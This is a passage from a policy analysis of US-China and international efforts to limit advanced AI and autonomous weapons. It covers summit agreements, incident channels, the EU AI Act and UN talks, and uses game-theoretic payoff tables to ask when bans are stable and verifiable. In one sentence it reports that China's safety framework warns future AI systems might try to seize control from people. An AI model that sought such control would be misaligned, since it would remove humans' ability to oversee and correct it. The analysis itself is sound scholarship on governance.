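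Individual members of the US Congress, such as Sanders and Casar, have supported a ban. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari also urged Congress to ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that people had to watch it.

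Other proposals would slow development without stopping it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, two months after an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep that lead as large as possible.

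Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asks how large a lead the United States would need before it felt safe slowing down. With a six-month lead, it could slow down by three months without any agreement if it would settle for a three-month lead, but it couldn't slow down at all if it insisted on twelve. Nobody Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer, and American policy seemed to imply that a larger lead was always better. If the lead a government considers safe grows along with its actual lead, it will never feel safe slowing down.

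Qian argues that Americans overestimate how quickly China could exploit a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing. This is a good argument for a slowdown lasting months, but a weaker one for a ban, which might have to last longer than any American lead.

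Trump has so far preferred voluntary measures. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Associated Press reported that on 29 September he and the leaders of major technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A company that ignored the accord would risk its reputation but face no legal penalty. The auditors might still collect information a government would need if it later decided on a ban.

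### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the channel lapsed when the American administration changed. Interest revived in 2026. Officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) said that Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, had alarmed both governments, and that they discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May.

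On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. An American official who speaks of an SI agreement therefore means an agreement about AI in general. Neither announcement mentions a pause or a ban.

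In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

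After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails", because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. In the same remarks he promised to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad. That would rule out one of Plan A's safeguards, which is that rivals could place new data centres in other countries.

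The incident channel could prevent a war without slowing AI development. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A quick message would make that mistake less likely. But neither government could use the channel to find out whether the other was secretly training a more powerful system, so they could not rely on it to verify a ban.

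Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and would then need a common threshold for an alert. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. A government that reports such an incident also reveals a weakness in its own systems, so it has the strongest reason to report incidents its rival would notice anyway.

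If a working channel made a race safer, states would have less to gain from a ban. But frequent alerts might convince leaders that the danger was greater than they had thought, which would strengthen the case for a ban.

China's government has acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI. In its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, it warned that future systems might try to seize control from people. In Shenzhen, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither statement commits China to any limit on its own development. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the earlier dialogue mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like past talks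 on climate. China's attendance is therefore weak evidence that it fears the technology.

### The European Union's bans

The European Union has banned some uses of AI without waiting for its rivals. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, score citizens on their social behaviour, or build facial-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. It also bars employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

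For these uses, a ban can easily be the dominant strategy. If a European employer uses AI to monitor workers' emotions, most of the harm falls on people in Europe. A similar system in China neither increases that harm nor makes the European one more useful. The EU therefore gains from its ban whatever China does. Foreign companies that sell in Europe must also obey the ban, so it doesn't put European companies at a disadvantage in their home market.

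The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where a rival's choice matters much more. It also doesn't ban superintelligence. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must then assess and reduce those risks. The draft superintelligence agreement would prohibit training runs at a tenth of that size. Europe's prohibitions show that a large economy will ban some kinds of AI unilaterally, but they are little evidence of what it would do if a ban could make it lose a war.

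### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, after talks that ran through the final night, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

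About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, and seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block it. Diplomats said some formal sessions had also been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure (InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026)).

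The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no state can block a resolution alone. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later 166 states supported another. The United States voted for both. In 2025 the United States, Russia and Israel voted against a further resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which 156 states supported. In October 2026, 163 states backed the committee's latest resolution. The American reversal came after a change of president, while the military value of the weapons had hardly changed in a year. A vote may therefore reflect a government's attitude to treaties more than its payoffs from the weapons.

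In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but the definition it proposed covered only weapons that nobody could stop after launch and that met several other conditions. An army could comply with such a ban and still field drones that chose their own targets, as long as someone could call them back. Barrett warned about this kind of treaty, which states join because it requires little of them.

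LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, which is surprising because both sides in its war depend on drones. Ukraine may hope that binding rules would restrain Russia, or expect that they would still permit the drones it needs. It may also have counted on Russia to block the proposal. A state gives up nothing by supporting a ban that another state is certain to block, so more states may support a ban at a consensus conference than would join a treaty.

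Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, without the opponents, as states did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. More than 160 states joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they wanted the option of using mines against a Russian attack. They had kept the ban for years even though Russia hadn't joined, but as an attack came to seem more likely, they expected to lose more by giving up mines that Russia could still use. States near a hostile army might leave a treaty on autonomous weapons for the same reason.

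### The payoffs for armies

Armies want autonomous weapons partly because of jamming. Operators control most small drones by radio, so an enemy can stop an attack by blocking the signal. A drone that can find and strike its target on its own can continue without it. If jamming stopped 60% of piloted drones and no autonomous ones, an army would need two and a half times as many piloted drones as autonomous ones to carry out the same number of attacks. Autonomy can also be cheap, because an army may only need to add software and a small computer to a drone it already makes.

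The next table uses invented payoffs for two armies. If neither army fields the weapons, each gets 0. If only one fields them, it gains 3 and its opponent loses 4. If both field them, each loses 1. The other rows subtract 4 from the payoffs in different ways.

| Added cost | Both ban | Permit alone | Ban alone | Both permit | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | −4 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
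| Escalation harms both armies, but only if both have the weapons | 0 | 3 | −4 | −5 | Chicken |
| Escalation harms both armies if either has the weapons | 0 | −1 | −8 | −5 | Stag hunt |
| Each army that uses the weapons pays the cost itself | 0 | −1 | −4 | −5 | Harmony |

Escalation is the danger that supporters of a ban and generals can most easily agree on, but it may not produce a stable ban. If accidental fighting starts only when two automated forces face each other, each army would still prefer to be the only one with the weapons. A ban becomes the dominant choice in the last row, where the weapons harm their user whatever its enemy does. Weapons that often hit their owner's troops would do such harm, and condemnation or lost trade after an attack on civilians might too, if it was severe enough.

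Military powers are unlikely to think the last row describes them, because they have more to fear from an enemy with the weapons than from a malfunction. A state that doesn't expect to fight a major war gives up almost nothing by banning them, which may explain much of the support for a ban at the United Nations.

The prisoner's dilemma in the first row is difficult to escape because compliance with a ban is hard to verify. An army that breaks the ban undetected gains 3. If inspectors catch it and the other army responds in kind, it ends up only 1 worse off than under the ban. By the formula for inspections, deterring a breach therefore requires at least a 75% chance of detection, compared with 32% in Gan's baseline. In the game of chicken, even certain detection would not deter a breach, because the other army would do better to keep complying with the ban than to respond in kind.

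Watching how armies use autonomous weapons may not help much. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that public information often can't establish how much people were involved in an individual attack. Witnesses can see that a drone struck a bus without knowing whether an operator chose the target.

Another problem is that autonomous weapons can be produced cheaply. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that armed groups and criminals could obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibited them. Armed groups don't sign treaties, though a ban might make the weapons harder to buy. If a government's main enemy has the weapons despite a ban, the government will compare the payoffs in the last two columns, where permitting is better in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

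### Narrower limits on military AI

The Red Cross wants states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon, those with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Armies have their own reasons to avoid unpredictable weapons, so a ban on those should be easier to agree on and keep. A ban on targeting people would have a larger effect, because soldiers are among the most common targets. CCW members agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but left armies free to use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Negotiators may likewise find it easier to prohibit one use of autonomy than the whole technology.

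Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of governments limiting autonomous weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022 without waiting for China or Russia, which suggests that the limit was close to a dominant strategy for all three. A computer that launched missiles by mistake could provoke a retaliatory strike that destroyed its own country. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. A state whose submarines would survive an attack also doesn't need to launch immediately, so it can leave the decision to people.

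Not every nuclear power would rank the outcomes this way. A government has a reason to automate its response if it fears that an attack could kill its leaders before they gave an order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose, though in most accounts a surviving crew still had to launch the missiles. The Lima statement also does not provide for inspections, and inspectors could hardly prove that no hidden program had launch authority. The statement can work without inspections if each side wants human control regardless of what the other does. But it covers only the decision to use the weapons, so people could still make that decision based on a mistaken warning from an AI system.

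In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi may have gone further. Bessent said they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement included this agreement. In its own account, China called for human control of AI but mentioned no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

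The answer to that question largely determines whether the agreement limits autonomous weapons at all. If approval of the whole operation is enough, a general could authorise an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their own targets. The United States could therefore accept the principle in Shenzhen and oppose binding rules in Geneva in the same week without contradicting itself. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

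A rule that required a person to approve each strike would burden armies much more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. Waiting for approval of each target would make it somewhat slower. In a fast battle, commanders might also approve whatever the machine recommended, which would meet the rule's wording but not its purpose.

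### Inferring payoffs from conduct

When a government permits a technology, it shows only that permitting looked better given what it expected its rival to do. Suppose that banning would make it better off by *a* if its rival banned, and worse off by *l* if its rival permitted. If it puts the chance of a rival ban at β, it permits when

βa < (1 − β)l

With *a* = 1 and *l* = 4, a government permits the technology whenever β is below 80%. It could race for years and still prefer a mutual ban. In a prisoner's dilemma, *a* is negative, so a government permits the technology regardless of what it expects others to do. A government that doesn't believe in the danger does the same, and may prefer mutual development to a mutual ban. Anyone who observes only the race can't tell these governments apart, even though each would respond to a different policy.

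| Why a government races | Would it accept an enforceable mutual ban? | Would it keep the ban if it could cheat unseen? | What could change its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No | Penalties or payments, with detection in time |
| Stag hunt with distrust | Yes | Yes | Evidence that its rival complies |
| Disbelief in the danger | No | No | Evidence that the danger is real |

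American conduct supports parts of all three explanations. The first two rows fit Bessent's claim that the United States can't pause because China won't, and the third fits Trump's description of the technology as almost completely good. If alarm over Mythos revived the talks with China, then new evidence of danger changed American policy before China had shown any restraint, which suggests that disbelief in the danger was part of why the United States was racing. But both governments also wanted a successful summit, and a new AI channel was an easy agreement to announce.

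In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leading state has less to gain from racing than its rival does. If the United States has a clear lead and still refuses to consider a pause, either its officials don't trust the lead, as Qian argues, or the model leaves out something they value. For example, they may object to stopping completely, which a pause in the model doesn't require. China is behind, but Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks it is close enough to believe it can catch up (quoted in VOA's report on the incident channel). A state in that position has more reason to race, so an observer would learn less from its refusal to stop.

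Domestic interests may also drive a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that the case for dropping safeguards to win rests on three false assumptions: that a lead will last, that safeguards slow development substantially, and that greater speed makes a country more secure. It cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. In Abiri's view, the policy survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. If he is right, evidence of China's restraint would change little, and voters would have to penalize politicians who support racing.

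Abiri's figure seems to conflict with Qian's claim that Chinese models have stayed well behind, but the two use different measures, and a small difference in test scores can represent months of work. The disagreement matters because a short-lived lead is less worth winning, which strengthens the case for a mutual ban. However, a short-lived lead also gives the leader less time to slow down on its own.

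Some policies don't help to distinguish the motives. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A government that wanted to win the race would do this, but so would one that followed Amodei's advice and sought a larger lead so that it could slow down without falling behind. The restrictions may also reflect which officials won an argument. Bessent has taken a harder line on China than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has favoured selling it chips, and Trump has acknowledged both views.

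Public statements can mislead too. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments were discussing guardrails while Trump rejected them in public. A commitment is better evidence if a government gives something up to make it or would suffer for breaking it. An American president could state in advance how large a lead would allow a slowdown, or what China would have to show before the United States stopped. If either condition was met and he refused to act, critics at home and abroad could hold him to his own terms.

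An offer to accept inspections would be even more informative. Suppose an observer considers the three explanations in the table equally likely. All three predict a race, so seeing one doesn't change the observer's estimates. The government then offers to open its largest data centres to its rival's inspectors if the rival does the same. If the chance of such an offer is 50% in a stag hunt, 20% in a prisoner's dilemma and 2% under disbelief, the observer should now put the chance of a stag hunt at 69%, a prisoner's dilemma at 28% and disbelief at 3%. These probabilities are invented, but an offer is good evidence whenever governments with one motive are much more likely to make it than governments with another.

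A government could also test its rival by switching off a large training cluster for three months, letting the rival check, and asking it to do the same. The loss would be limited if the rival refused. A rival that didn't believe in the danger would probably decline unless it wanted something else in return. A distrustful rival in a stag hunt might match the halt once it had seen the evidence, but so might a patient rival in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would want the cooperation to continue. The two would behave differently only when they had a chance to cheat without being caught, and by then the first government might have stopped training for good.
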